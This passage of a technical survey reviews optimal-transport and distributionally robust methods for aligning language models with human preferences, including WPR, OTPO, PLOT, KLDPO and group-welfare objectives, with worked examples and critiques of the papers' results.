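| Instruction-tuned | 0.228 |
| Pretrained only | 0.083 |
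| Spectrum-tuned | 0.069 |

Spectrum Tuning was better than the pretrained models in 10 of 21 cases, tied in 10 and worse in one. The pretrained models therefore already had most of the spectrum-tuned models' advantage over the instruction-tuned ones. They matched the spread of opinion fairly well before ordinary post-training removed that match, which supports the earlier account of preference collapse.

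Spectrum Tuning also made the models more usable than pretrained ones, raising the probability they put on valid answers from about 50% to over 90%. On general capability tests, they performed about as well as the pretrained models but worse than the instruction-tuned ones. As Sorensen and colleagues note, a developer who wants both a capable assistant and realistic proportions may need two models.

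### Cross-entropy or a transport loss

Many of these studies measure success with the Wasserstein distance but train with cross-entropy or a KL divergence. These two losses have the same gradient because they differ only by the entropy of people's answers, which training cannot change. Both are lowest when $q=p$, as is the Wasserstein distance, so the choice of loss affects the final result only when the model cannot match the shares exactly, as on new questions.

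Suh and colleagues compared the Wasserstein and KL losses by training Llama-2-7B on OpinionQA. Both losses led to similar Wasserstein distances on held-out questions, but the Wasserstein loss led to a higher KL divergence. They chose the KL loss, which does not require the options to have an order.

Cao and colleagues found a clearer advantage for the KL loss. On familiar questions in African countries left out of training, similarity was 0.881 with the KL loss and 0.774 with a Wasserstein loss. They scored this comparison only with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which ignores how close answers are on a scale. Cross-entropy scored 0.809, although it should train exactly like the KL loss if both use the full shares. Something else must have differed between the runs, which also makes the Wasserstein result harder to interpret.

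With individual answers, there is a stronger reason to avoid the Wasserstein distance. Suppose each training example records one person's answer $y$ on a numbered scale. The cost of moving all the model's probability to $y$ is $\sum_k q_k|k-y|$, and its average over people is

$$\sum_k q_k\,\mathbb{E}\,|k-y|$$

This is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the median answer. Among people who gave an opinion on the climate question, the median answer is "somewhat good", so the model would give that answer every time. Cross-entropy doesn't have this bias, because averaging $-\log q_y$ over people gives the cross-entropy with the true shares.

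Small groups of respondents cause a milder version of the problem. Among people with an opinion on the climate question, 8.5% say "very bad". A random sample of five of these people includes nobody with this view 64% of the time. If a model trains on many such samples and cannot distinguish them, it minimizes the average Wasserstein distance by giving "very bad" no probability.

Using the order of the answers could help most when data are sparse. If ten people answer on a scale from 1 to 10, some points will be empty by chance. Suppose several people choose 7 and nobody chooses 8. Cross-entropy penalises probability on 8 as much as probability on 1, whereas a loss that uses the order penalises probability on 8 less because 8 is close to 7.

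The Cramér distance uses the order of the outcomes without the Wasserstein distance's bias towards the median. It sums the squared gaps between cumulative shares, so its average over random samples is lowest at the true distribution. *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients* (2017) compared the losses on predicting the year of a song, a task with many ordered outcomes. The Cramér loss gave the smallest squared error. The Wasserstein loss trained slowly and did somewhat better with larger batches, as expected if small samples were causing the bias. The Cramér distance therefore seems a better candidate than the Wasserstein distance for a survey with long scales and few respondents, though this evidence comes from a small network, not a language model.

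Any loss that uses the order of the options must assign each one a position. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) follows the usual convention for measuring distances, which leaves out "Refused" and gives neutral options such as "No difference" the mean value of the other options. A training loss that did this would treat someone who sees no difference as halfway between two opposing camps, and it would ignore how often the model refuses. Cross-entropy doesn't use the order, so it can treat "don't know" as one more option and train the model to choose it 6% of the time if 6% of the group does.

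## Transport costs between tokens

The options on a survey scale have an order, so the distances between them are easy to define. Tokens have no order, but a language model represents each one by a list of numbers called an embedding, and words with similar uses tend to have nearby embeddings. Several methods use the distances between embeddings as transport costs. These costs depend on how similar words are and do not account for disagreement between people.

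### A penalty for drift that recognises similar words

*Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, 2026) introduces Wasserstein Policy Regularization (WPR), which replaces RLHF's usual KL penalty with a transport distance between the next-token distributions of the trained and reference policies.

One example is a model that has to name the small cat in a picture. The reference policy favours "cat", one trained policy favours "kitten" and another favours "table". The KL divergence from the reference is infinite for both trained policies, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is the same for both. Only the Wasserstein distance is smaller for the policy that favours "kitten".

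The same thing happens when no probability is zero. Suppose the reference policy gives "cat", "kitten" and "table" probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. One policy moves 0.3 from "cat" to "kitten", and another moves 0.3 from "cat" to "table". The KL divergence is 0.32 in both cases. If "kitten" is 0.2 away from "cat" and "table" is 1 away from both, the Wasserstein distance is 0.06 for the first policy and 0.3 for the second.

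### From a distance to a penalty on each token

Reinforcement learning needs a separate penalty for each token the policy writes. Na and colleagues derive one from the entropy-smoothed transport problem. At each position, they minimise

$$\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}P_{ij} + \frac1\lambda\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}(\log P_{ij}-1)$$

where the row sums of the plan $P$ equal the policy's probabilities $\pi_i$ and the column sums equal the reference probabilities. The factor $1/\lambda$ corresponds to $\varepsilon$ in the background section. Attaching a multiplier $\varphi_i$ to each row constraint and $\psi_j$ to each column constraint, and setting the derivative with respect to $P_{ij}$ to zero, gives

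$$C_{ij} + \frac1\lambda\log P_{ij} - \varphi_i - \psi_j = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad P_{ij} = e^{\lambda\varphi_i}\,e^{-\lambda C_{ij}}\,e^{\lambda\psi_j}$$

The Sinkhorn algorithm finds the factors $u_i = e^{\lambda\varphi_i}$, which give the multipliers $\varphi_i = \frac1\lambda\log u_i$. These are the dual variables, and $\varphi_i$ is the rate at which the smoothed distance grows as the policy gives token $i$ more probability. WPR subtracts $\beta\varphi_i$ from the reward whenever the policy writes that token. In the example, without smoothing, $\varphi$ is 0.2 higher for "kitten" than for "cat" under the first policy, and 1 higher for "table" than for "cat" under the second. The KL penalty is $\log(0.4/0.1) = 1.39$ both for "kitten" under the first policy and for "table" under the second.

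The paper prints the formula as $\varphi = -\frac1\lambda\log u$, but its proof defines $u$ as $e^{\lambda\varphi}$, which implies a plus sign. The minus sign would reward the policy for writing tokens it already overuses. The instructions that Na and colleagues published with their code list the settings but not this formula, so they do not show which sign the code uses. The experiments probably used the plus sign, because the measured penalty rose with the KL penalty (a correlation of 0.917), and a minus sign would have made it fall.

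The paper also contradicts itself about $\lambda$. The main text says a small $\lambda$ makes the transport plan too sharp, but an appendix says it makes the plan too soft. The appendix is right, since a smaller $\lambda$ gives the entropy term more weight.

Subtracting $\beta\varphi_i$ is equivalent to penalising the smoothed distance only up to a term that is the same for every candidate at one position but depends on the text so far, which the policy has written. Adding a number to every $\varphi_i$ and subtracting it from every $\psi_j$ also leaves the dual problem unchanged, so the penalty's zero point can differ between contexts. Training could therefore favour a word because it leads to a context with a lower zero point.

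A transport penalty does not prevent preference collapse either. With a one-token answer and exact transport, the optimal policy moves each token's reference probability to the token with the highest reward minus $\beta$ times the distance. Suppose the reference policy gives "yes" and "no" equal probability, the distance between them is 1, and the reward for "yes" is higher by 0.405, the gap fitted to a 60–40 preference split. Then "yes" gets all the probability if $\beta$ is below 0.405 and keeps half if $\beta$ is above it, so no value of $\beta$ makes the 60–40 split the unique optimum.

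### Making the calculation affordable

The cost $C_{ij}$ is the Euclidean distance between two token embeddings in the fine-tuned starting model. A table of costs for every pair in the vocabulary would not fit in memory, so Na and colleagues keep only each token's 512 nearest neighbours and treat all other tokens as infinitely far away. At each position, they also keep only the token actually written and the 128 most likely tokens under each policy, and pool the remaining probability in a dummy token, which leaves at most 258 entries.

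With these shortcuts, 1,000 training steps took 4.59 hours instead of 4.48, an increase of 2.5%. Peak memory rose more, from 64 to 79 gigabytes. The first shortcut also limits how well the cost reflects differences in meaning. If neither "dog" nor "table" is among the nearest neighbours of "cat", both are infinitely far from it.

### Win rates against the KL penalty

Na and colleagues trained Gemma-2B to summarise Reddit posts and to hold dialogues based on HH-RLHF. For each comparison, they had GPT-4o judge answers to 50 randomly chosen prompts, and they repeated this five times. The table shows win rates for some of the penalties.

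| Penalty | Summaries, against KL | Dialogue, against KL | Summaries, against starting model | Dialogue, against starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL (reverse) | – | – | 0.848 | 0.828 |
| Forward KL | 0.040 | 0.564 | 0.316 | 0.808 |
| Total variation | 0.052 | 0.376 | 0.364 | 0.748 |
| Chi-squared | 0.540 | 0.344 | 0.904 | 0.796 |
| WPR | 0.608 | 0.616 | 0.924 | 0.852 |

With 250 comparisons, the standard error is about three percentage points, so WPR's lead over the KL penalty on Gemma-2B is unlikely to come from the choice of prompts, though it could partly reflect luck in training. WPR's win rate on summaries with Gemma-7B was 0.532, which is compatible with no difference. CodeGemma-7B solved 8.8% of programming problems with WPR and 8.3% with the KL penalty.

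The comparison with total variation is probably unfair, even though total variation seems an ideal control because it equals the Wasserstein distance when all tokens are equally far apart. The paper gives the total variation penalty for a token as $\frac12|1-\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi|$. A token whose probability has fallen from 0.4 to 0.1 therefore gets a penalty of 1.5, while one that has risen from 0.1 to 0.4 gets only 0.375. If the program subtracts this penalty from the reward, as WPR's training algorithm does with its own, it pushes the policy further away from tokens it already underuses. Forward KL has a similar fault, which may explain why both did so badly on summaries. The ordinary KL penalty doesn't have this problem, so it is the fairest baseline.

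### What the Sinkhorn iterations suggest

One experiment casts doubt on whether WPR works because it accounts for meaning. On summaries, its win rate against the KL penalty was 0.328 with 5 Sinkhorn iterations, 0.608 with 10 and 0.536 with 30. If the gain came from measuring the transport distance accurately, 30 iterations should do at least as well as 10. The difference between 10 and 30 could be chance, but the drop at 5 is far too large to be. Na and colleagues attribute that drop to insufficient convergence.

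The number of iterations may also matter because it changes the strength of the penalty. On one of the datasets, the ten most likely next tokens were on average 3.6 to 3.8 apart. With $\lambda=100$, the factor $e^{-\lambda C_{ij}}$ for such a pair is around $e^{-370}$, so the early updates hardly move any probability between different tokens. If one ignores those moves entirely, $n$ updates starting from $u=v=1$ give

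$$\varphi_i \approx \frac1\lambda\Big[(n-1)\log\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref},i}} + \log\pi_i\Big]$$

This is a KL penalty with weight $\beta(n-1)/\lambda$ plus a small entropy bonus, the same form as Soft Preference Learning. At the default settings for summaries, the weight is 0.0045. Na and colleagues chose 0.005 when they searched for the best ordinary KL penalty. The table gives the weight for their other runs, assuming that $\beta$ stayed at 0.05.

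| Iterations | $\lambda$ | Implied KL weight | Win rate against KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 0.002 | 0.328 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.00225 | 0.612 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.0045 | 0.608 |
| 10 | 50 | 0.009 | 0.564 |
| 30 | 100 | 0.0145 | 0.536 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.045 | 0.552 |

From the second row down, a stronger implied penalty mostly goes with a lower win rate. But the first two rows have almost the same implied weight and very different results, so the strength of the KL term cannot fully explain them.

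Other evidence suggests that the transport penalty does respond to meaning. Na and colleagues allowed up to 50 iterations on the dialogue data and report convergence there. They also compared the trained and reference policies' answers using BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. On dialogue, a lower transport penalty went with greater similarity (a correlation of 0.17), while the KL penalty showed almost no relation (0.02). On summaries the correlations were closer, at 0.22 for the transport penalty and 0.17 for the KL penalty.

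Changing the distance from Euclidean to cosine gave a win rate of 0.644, and using Gemma-7B's embeddings for the 2B model gave 0.556. Both versions still base the cost on meaning, so a run with the embeddings randomly shuffled among the tokens would test more directly whether meaning matters.

### Weighting tokens by a transport plan

DPO can use transport between tokens without changing its reference policy or adding a penalty. Its implicit reward is a sum over tokens, in which each token contributes $q = \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, computed from its probability given the text before it. Every token counts equally, including filler. Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization*, give each token a weight $\omega$, so the reward gap becomes

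$$\sum_i \omega^w_i q^w_i - \sum_j \omega^l_j q^l_j$$

for chosen answer $w$ and rejected answer $l$. The method, OTPO, takes the weights from a transport plan $\Gamma$ between the tokens of the two answers. The cost $M_{ij}$ is the Euclidean distance between the model's last-layer representations of token $i$ in the chosen answer and token $j$ in the rejected one. These representations depend on the preceding text, unlike the fixed embeddings in WPR. The plan minimises

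$$\sum_{i,j}\Gamma_{ij}M_{ij} + \varepsilon_1\sum_{i,j}\Gamma_{ij}\log\Gamma_{ij} + \varepsilon_2\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\Gamma\mathbf 1\,\|\,\mathbf 1) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\Gamma^{\top}\mathbf 1\,\|\,\mathbf 1)\big]$$

In ordinary transport, the row and column sums are fixed, so every token keeps its original weight of 1. Here the last term only discourages departures from 1, so the plan can leave out tokens with no close counterpart. OTPO uses the row and column sums as weights, after rescaling them so that each answer's total equals the length of the shorter answer. As with APLOT's margins for reward models, the transport plan adjusts a pairwise loss, and training does not minimise the transport cost itself.

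Suppose each answer has two tokens. The first tokens have identical representations, and all other pairs are 2 apart. With $\varepsilon_1=1$ and $\varepsilon_2=0.2$, values Li and colleagues use, the first token gets a weight of 1.51 and the second gets 0.49.

Li and colleagues argue that the content two answers share is more likely to address the question. Emphasising that content seems odd in DPO, which learns from differences. If two answers begin with the same words, each of those words has the same $q$ in both. If each also has the same weight in both, these words cancel out of the reward gap, so emphasising them only takes weight away from words that differ.

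Li and colleagues tested the weighting by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on its own answers to UltraFeedback prompts, using a reward model to choose the best and worst answers. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Token weights | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal to 1 (DPO) | 48.1 | 51.5 | 2,168 |
| Uniform within each answer, equal totals | 52.6 | 46.4 | 1,796 |
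| Cosine similarity to the other answer | 53.3 | 46.1 | 1,757 |
| Transport plan (OTPO) | 53.4 | 47.6 | 1,791 |

Equalising the total weights accounts for 4.5 of the 5.2 points that OTPO gains over DPO on the length-controlled measure. Transport adds another 0.8 points, only 0.1 more than a simple similarity score does. In three other combinations of Llama models and datasets, OTPO beat DPO by 0.5 to 1.7 points. On HelpSteer2, it scored 29.6, compared with 28.6 for the batch-sorting method AOT.

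The summarisation results are more favourable. With Qwen-2.5-3B, OTPO's win rate was 8.6 points higher than that of the next-best method, SamPO. SamPO also equalises the total weight of the two answers, so length correction alone is unlikely to explain OTPO's lead, although Li and colleagues did not repeat the comparison with similarity weights on this task. Two human experts preferred the OTPO-trained Llama model to its starting model on 62% and 64% of 50 questions, compared with 46% and 50% for the DPO-trained model. On GSM8K, however, OTPO training lowered the Llama model's accuracy from 75.6% to 70.5%, while the DPO-trained model scored 75.0%.

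### A transport loss towards favoured tokens

Zhu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PLOT*, add a transport loss to an existing training method:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{existing}} + \alpha\, W_1(\pi_\theta, P), \qquad \alpha = 8$$

The loss compares the model's next-token distribution with a target $P$ based on token counts. For each token, Zhu and colleagues subtract its frequency in the rejected answers from its frequency in the preferred ones. They then subtract the lowest difference from all of them, so that none is negative, and rescale the results to sum to one.

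This target is much less informative than it sounds. If $d_i$ is the difference for token $i$, the differences sum to zero, so for a vocabulary of $n$ tokens the target is

$$P_i = \frac1n\Big(1+\frac{d_i}{m}\Big), \qquad m = -\min_j d_j$$

A token that is equally common in preferred and rejected answers gets a target of exactly $1/n$, where $n$ is the vocabulary size. For Llama 3, which has about 128,000 tokens, this is about 0.0008%. The target is the same in every context, whether the next word should complete a refusal or name a capital city. A model that matched these targets would write near-random text, so the existing loss has to prevent this.

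The cost is also a poor measure of meaning. Zhu and colleagues take the length $\|e_i\|$ of each embedding, its distance from the origin, and set

$$c_{ij} = \big|\,\|e_i\| - \|e_j\|\,\big|$$

If the transport cost between two tokens is the absolute difference in the lengths of their embeddings, all tokens lie on a line. They then need to be sorted only once, and the exact Wasserstein distance can be computed from the cumulative probabilities. But two embeddings of equal length have a cost of zero even if they point in opposite directions. The cost is never larger than the distance between the embeddings, and it can be far smaller.

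Zhu and colleagues nevertheless found that adding PLOT lowered the attack success rate for every attack, model and training method they tried, including AOT. They trained three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on 4,000 harmlessness examples and measured how often six kinds of attack from HarmBench produced harmful content. The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-3B trained with DPO under three of the attacks.

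| Added loss | Direct requests from an attacker model | Few-shot attack | Gradient-based attack (GCG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5% | 25.8% | 30.1% |
| Token-frequency reward (DEFT) | 5.7% | 19.3% | 28.4% |
| Transport, all tokens equally far apart | 4.9% | 17.8% | 27.3% |
| Transport, embedding cost (PLOT) | 4.4% | 16.9% | 26.8% |

Treating all tokens as equally distant preserves 87% to 90% of the improvement on these attacks, so the embedding cost adds little. In a smaller test on direct requests, the success rate was 8.6% for DPO, 5.8% with a Jensen-Shannon loss in place of transport, and 4.3% with PLOT. KL produced infinite values, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to small probabilities across a large vocabulary. A more direct explanation is that the target assigns exactly zero probability to the token with the lowest $d_i$. A small amount of smoothing would fix this, so KL's failure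 does not show that transport is necessary.

PLOT increased DPO's training time by only 2.7%. DPO alone lowered the length-controlled AlpacaEval score, a measure of general answer quality, from 17.9% to 13.6%, while DPO with PLOT lowered it to 14.1%. But the target is nearly uniform, so it is hard to see why the loss should make a model refuse harmful requests more often.

### Weights from attention

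If OTPO works because it finds the important tokens, a method that finds them without transport should work too. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) test such a method, AttentionPO, in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*. They show the reference model both answers and ask which is better. The model replies with a one-token verdict, and they use the attention from that verdict to each token in the answers to weight the tokens. This attention indicates how strongly the model draws on each token in its verdict.

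The method averages the attention over the last layer's heads and repeats the comparison with the answers in the opposite order. It corrects for the model's tendency to attend heavily to the first token, then scales the weights so that each answer's weights sum to its length. This requires two extra forward passes per training pair but no transport plan.

Huang and colleagues compared the methods on two Llama-3-8B models, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

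| Model and method | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model after fine-tuning, DPO | 22.9 | 17.7 | 6.54 | 38.5 |
| Base model after fine-tuning, OTPO | 24.2 | 14.4 | 6.22 | 46.3 |
| Base model after fine-tuning, AttentionPO | 21.6 | 20.2 | 6.52 | 49.7 |
| Instruct model, DPO | 49.0 | 44.7 | 6.73 | 54.0 |
| Instruct model, OTPO | 51.3 | 44.7 | 6.91 | 52.6 |
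| Instruct model, AttentionPO | 60.8 | 58.3 | 7.19 | 52.1 |

AttentionPO beat OTPO on six of the eight measures, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval with the Instruct model, so useful token weights don't require transport. The experiment doesn't isolate attention as the cause of the improvement, because OTPO gives both answers the same total weight, while AttentionPO lets a longer answer count for more. The comparison may also disadvantage OTPO, since most of the other baselines used settings that an earlier study had tuned for them.

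### Opposites and negations

Embeddings reflect how words are used, and opposites often appear in the same contexts. "Safe" and "unsafe" both describe medicines, roads and investments. Their embeddings may therefore be close, although replacing one with the other reverses a sentence's meaning.

Suppose a reference policy would call a medicine "safe", and the distance from "safe" is 0.2 for "unsafe" and 0.4 for "harmless". A transport penalty is then half as large for moving probability to "unsafe", which reverses the meaning, as for moving it to "harmless", which hardly changes it. A KL penalty doesn't account for meaning either, but it would penalise both moves equally if the probabilities were the same.

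An accurate reward model would give a false claim about a medicine a low reward, because it scores the complete answer. But one reason for a drift penalty is to limit the damage when the reward model is wrong, and a smaller penalty for replacing a word with its opposite weakens that protection.

OTPO has a related problem with negation. If the chosen answer is "The medicine is not safe for children" and the rejected one is "The medicine is safe for children", they differ only in the word "not". Because "not" has no exact counterpart in the rejected answer, OTPO may give it less weight than the words the answers share. Representations that depend on context could help, because "safe" has a different representation after "not" than after "is". But a model's last layer mainly serves to predict the next token, so two tokens can also have similar representations because similar words are likely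 to follow them.

Attention seems to handle this case better. In the Instruct model, the tokens with the highest average weights included "No", "doesn", "wouldn" and "didn". Huang and colleagues did not test whether this emphasis caused the higher scores. The benchmarks in all of these papers rate whole answers, so they don't measure how often a method confuses a statement with its opposite.

A distance between complete sentences could account for negation. Such a distance would be hard to use in WPR, because WPR compares candidates for the next token before the rest of the sentence exists.

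## Training for shifted populations and the worst-served group

Preference data record the choices of the people who supplied them, but the model's later users may want something else. Distributionally robust training prepares for this by minimising the worst average loss over all data distributions near the one collected:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{P\,:\,D(P,\hat P)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

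Here $z$ is one training example (a prompt, two answers and a label), $\ell$ is the loss on it, and $\hat P$ is the distribution of the collected examples. The radius $\rho$ limits how far another distribution $P$ can be from $\hat P$, as measured by $D$. $D$ therefore compares datasets, not reward scores, opinions or answers.

### Two neighbourhoods of a dataset

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to the DPO loss in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*. They measure the difference between datasets with the KL divergence in KLDPO and with the Wasserstein distance in WDPO.

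The KL neighbourhood contains only reweighted versions of the data. If 80 people voted for answer A and 20 for B, it can include populations that split 70–30 or 60–40. If all 100 voted for A, it includes no population in which anyone votes for B. The Wasserstein neighbourhood can also contain new examples, with a reworded answer or the opposite label, as long as the total distance moved is small. How many labels can flip depends on the distance the designer assigns to a flip.

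Nobody can search all these datasets during training, so both methods approximate the inner maximum. For KLDPO, let $q_i$ be the weight of example $i$ in the data, $p_i$ its weight in the worst case and $\ell_i$ its loss. With multipliers $\lambda$ for the KL limit and $\mu$ for the sum of the weights, the worst case satisfies

$$\ell_i - \lambda\Big(\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}+1\Big) - \mu = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p_i \propto q_i\,e^{\ell_i/\lambda}$$

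The exact $\lambda$ depends on $\rho$, but Xu and colleagues replace it with a fixed temperature $\tau$. Each training step computes the losses, weights every example by $e^{\ell_i/\tau}$ so that the examples the policy gets most wrong count most, and follows the gradient of the weighted loss.

WDPO adds a gradient penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) + \rho\,\sqrt{\tfrac1n\textstyle\sum_i \|\nabla_z\,\ell(z_i;\theta)\|^2}$$

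Moving an example a short distance in the worst direction raises its loss by about the distance times the size of the gradient, so a policy with small gradients sees a smaller rise in loss when the data shifts slightly. But text and labels are discrete, so an implementation needs a continuous stand-in such as token embeddings. A penalty computed only on embeddings protects against changes of wording, but not directly against a shift to a population that wants the opposite answer.

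### Data requirements and experiments

For policies whose log-probabilities are linear in known features, up to normalisation, Xu and colleagues bound the distance between the parameters learned from $n$ examples and the best robust parameters. The bound shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$ for both methods and like $n^{-1/2}$ for ordinary DPO, so halving it takes 16 times as much data instead of 4 times. They leave open whether a better analysis would close this gap. KLDPO's bound also contains a constant that grows exponentially with the largest possible loss.

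The proof seems to have a gap. It bounds the sampling error for a policy fixed in advance, then applies that bound to a policy trained on the same sample. A bound that holds for all policies at once would probably add a factor that depends on the number of parameters, without changing the rate.

The experiments simulate a change of population by changing the reward that produces the preferences. In one experiment, GPT-2 learned from labels based on a reward that weighted "fear" at 0.9 and "anger" at 0.1, and the evaluation gradually shifted the weight to anger. DPO did best near the training mixture but got worse as the weights changed, while both robust methods stayed stable. In another experiment, Llama-3.2-1B learned from pairs of quality scores such as helpfulness and coherence. Both robust methods beat DPO on all five evaluation scores, three of which were not used in training.

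Xu and colleagues also trained on an overall quality score and tested on standard benchmarks.

| Model and method | Instruction following (IFEval) | Mathematics (MATH) | Multi-step reasoning (MUSR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, DPO | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, WDPO ($\rho=0.01$) | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, KLDPO ($\tau=0.05$) | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, DPO | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
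| Llama-3.2-3B, WDPO ($\rho=0.005$) | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, KLDPO ($\tau=0.005$) | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, KLDPO ($\tau=0.01$) | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

These gains are weak evidence about different populations, because most of the tests have checkable answers. After DPO, the 8B model was worse at mathematics than the 1B model, so DPO had probably damaged it. KLDPO may just have done less damage. WDPO needs a second gradient computation, and Xu and colleagues did not run it on the 8B model.

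### Two groups with opposite preferences

Suppose 80% of people get a utility of 1 from answer A and 0 from answer B, and the other 20% get the reverse. A policy that gives A with probability $q$ has an expected utility of $q$ for the majority and $1-q$ for the minority.

| Aim | Share of A | Majority's utility | Minority's utility | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 100% | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
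| Proportional answers | 80% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.68 |
| Best result for the worst-off group | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

One family of objectives contains all three. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, use it to decide whose feedback to collect, but it also applies to a policy's answers. With weights $w_g$ and utilities $u_g$ for the groups, the objective is to maximise

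$$\sum_g w_g\,\frac{u_g^{\,c}}{c}, \qquad\text{which in the example gives}\qquad \frac{q}{1-q} = 4^{1/(1-c)}$$

As $c$ rises to 1, the policy approaches always answering A. At $c=0$, where a logarithm replaces the power, it answers A 80% of the time. At $c=-5$ it does so 56% of the time, and this share approaches 50% as $c$ falls further. The logarithmic case is Nash welfare, one of the three rules that Zhong and colleagues analyse for groups with known members. Here it gives answers in proportion to group size only if the weights equal the group sizes. If the groups are weighted equally, the policy answers A 50% of the time.

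A policy can protect a group without representing it. If we add an answer C that everyone values at 0.6, the worst-group policy gives C every time, because each group then gets 0.6 instead of 0.5. The minority is better off than under the other two policies, but it never gets its preferred answer. A policy that gives answers in proportion to first choices would give that answer 20% of the time and never give C.

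KLDPO can produce proportional answers without aiming for them. With many labels for a prompt and a flexible policy, its weighted gradient is zero when the predicted odds for A are $4^{\tau/(1+\tau)}$, instead of 4 under DPO. For a uniform reference policy and $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy raises these odds to the tenth power:

| Method | Share of A |
|---|---|
| DPO | 99.9999% |
| KLDPO, $\tau=1$ | 99.9% |
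| KLDPO, $\tau=0.1$ | 78% |
| KLDPO, $\tau=0.05$ | 66% |
| KLDPO, $\tau=0.005$ | 52% |

Robust training therefore counteracts the sharpening that causes preference collapse. The result is exactly proportional when $\tau=\beta/(1-\beta)$, which is 0.11 here, but the method provides no basis for choosing that value.

### Methods that use groups

KLDPO does not need to know who belongs to which group. Two methods from 2024 protect groups explicitly. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, estimate the groups from the comparisons by expectation-maximisation, which alternates between guessing which group made each comparison and refitting a reward model for each group. The policy then maximises the lowest group's average reward, with the usual KL penalty:

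$$\max_\pi\ \min_g\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_g(x,y)\big] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

They also prove a lower bound on what a group loses when everyone shares a single reward model. The bound is higher when the group's preferences are more distinctive and when the group makes up a smaller share of the population. In their film-review example, the majority wanted positive reviews and the minority wanted short ones. Training on a single reward produced reviews that were positive but not short.

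The max-min solution depends on the zero point of each group's rewards, which comparisons do not determine, so developers have to choose one for each group. In the 80–20 example without the KL penalty, subtracting 1 from both of the minority's rewards changes the best policy from an even mixture to always answering B, because the minority now has a lower expected reward than the majority under any mixture.

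Group Robust Preference Optimization, a method by Ramesh and colleagues, uses a separate dataset for each known group. As Xu and colleagues describe it, the method minimises a weighted sum of the groups' DPO losses, with the weights chosen to make that sum as large as possible. (Its abbreviation, GRPO, also refers to an unrelated reinforcement-learning method.) In the 80–20 example, any step towards A raises the minority's loss and any step towards B raises the majority's, so the solution is to stay at the reference policy. If the reference policy answers A 95% of the time, the trained policy does too.

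Later work tries to reduce the computation such methods need or to make the choice of welfare rule explicit. *MPO* (2025) criticises MaxMin-RLHF for unstable training and for the computation its several reward models require, and proposes a post-processing step instead. Zhong and colleagues keep the welfare rule separate from the estimation of each group's rewards, but they take the groups and their weights as given.

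### How much welfare comparisons can lose

Maximising average utility is also harder than the table suggests, because comparisons do not record utilities. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the resulting loss. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy it trains, in the worst case over populations and with unlimited data. A distortion of 2 means that the policy may achieve only half the best achievable average utility.

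In their model, utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a person prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma\big(b(u(y)-u(y'))\big)$. A larger $b$ means that people choose their preferred answer more reliably. (The papers write $\beta$ for $b$.)

Suppose 80% of people value A at 0.1 and B at 0, while 20% value A at 0 and B at 1. The average utility is 0.08 for A and 0.2 for B. With $b=10$, 58% of choices favour A, so a method that follows the majority picks A and has a distortion of 2.5 on this population. With $b=1$, the people with a weak preference choose almost at random, so only 47% of choices favour A and the same method picks B. We can therefore sometimes learn how strongly people feel from the noise in their choices.

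With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac b2\cdot\frac{1+e^{-b}}{1-e^{-b}}$$

which is 1.08 for $b=1$ and 5.0 for $b=10$. Nash Learning from Human Feedback (NLHF) attains this limit. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats on average in head-to-head comparisons. RLHF and DPO do worse. For large $b$, their distortion is at least about $b$ when the policy can move freely. When it must stay near a reference policy, the distortion can grow exponentially with $b$, or without any bound if the two answers in a pair are not sampled independently.

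*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues including Haghtalab, partly defends standard training. It traces the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the reference policy gives. For RLHF with a limit on the size of rewards, the distortion in a representative case is of order $bB$ up to logarithmic factors, where $B$ bounds the log-ratio between the two distributions of answers. If the distributions match, the distortion is of order $b$, which is the best possible up to a constant.

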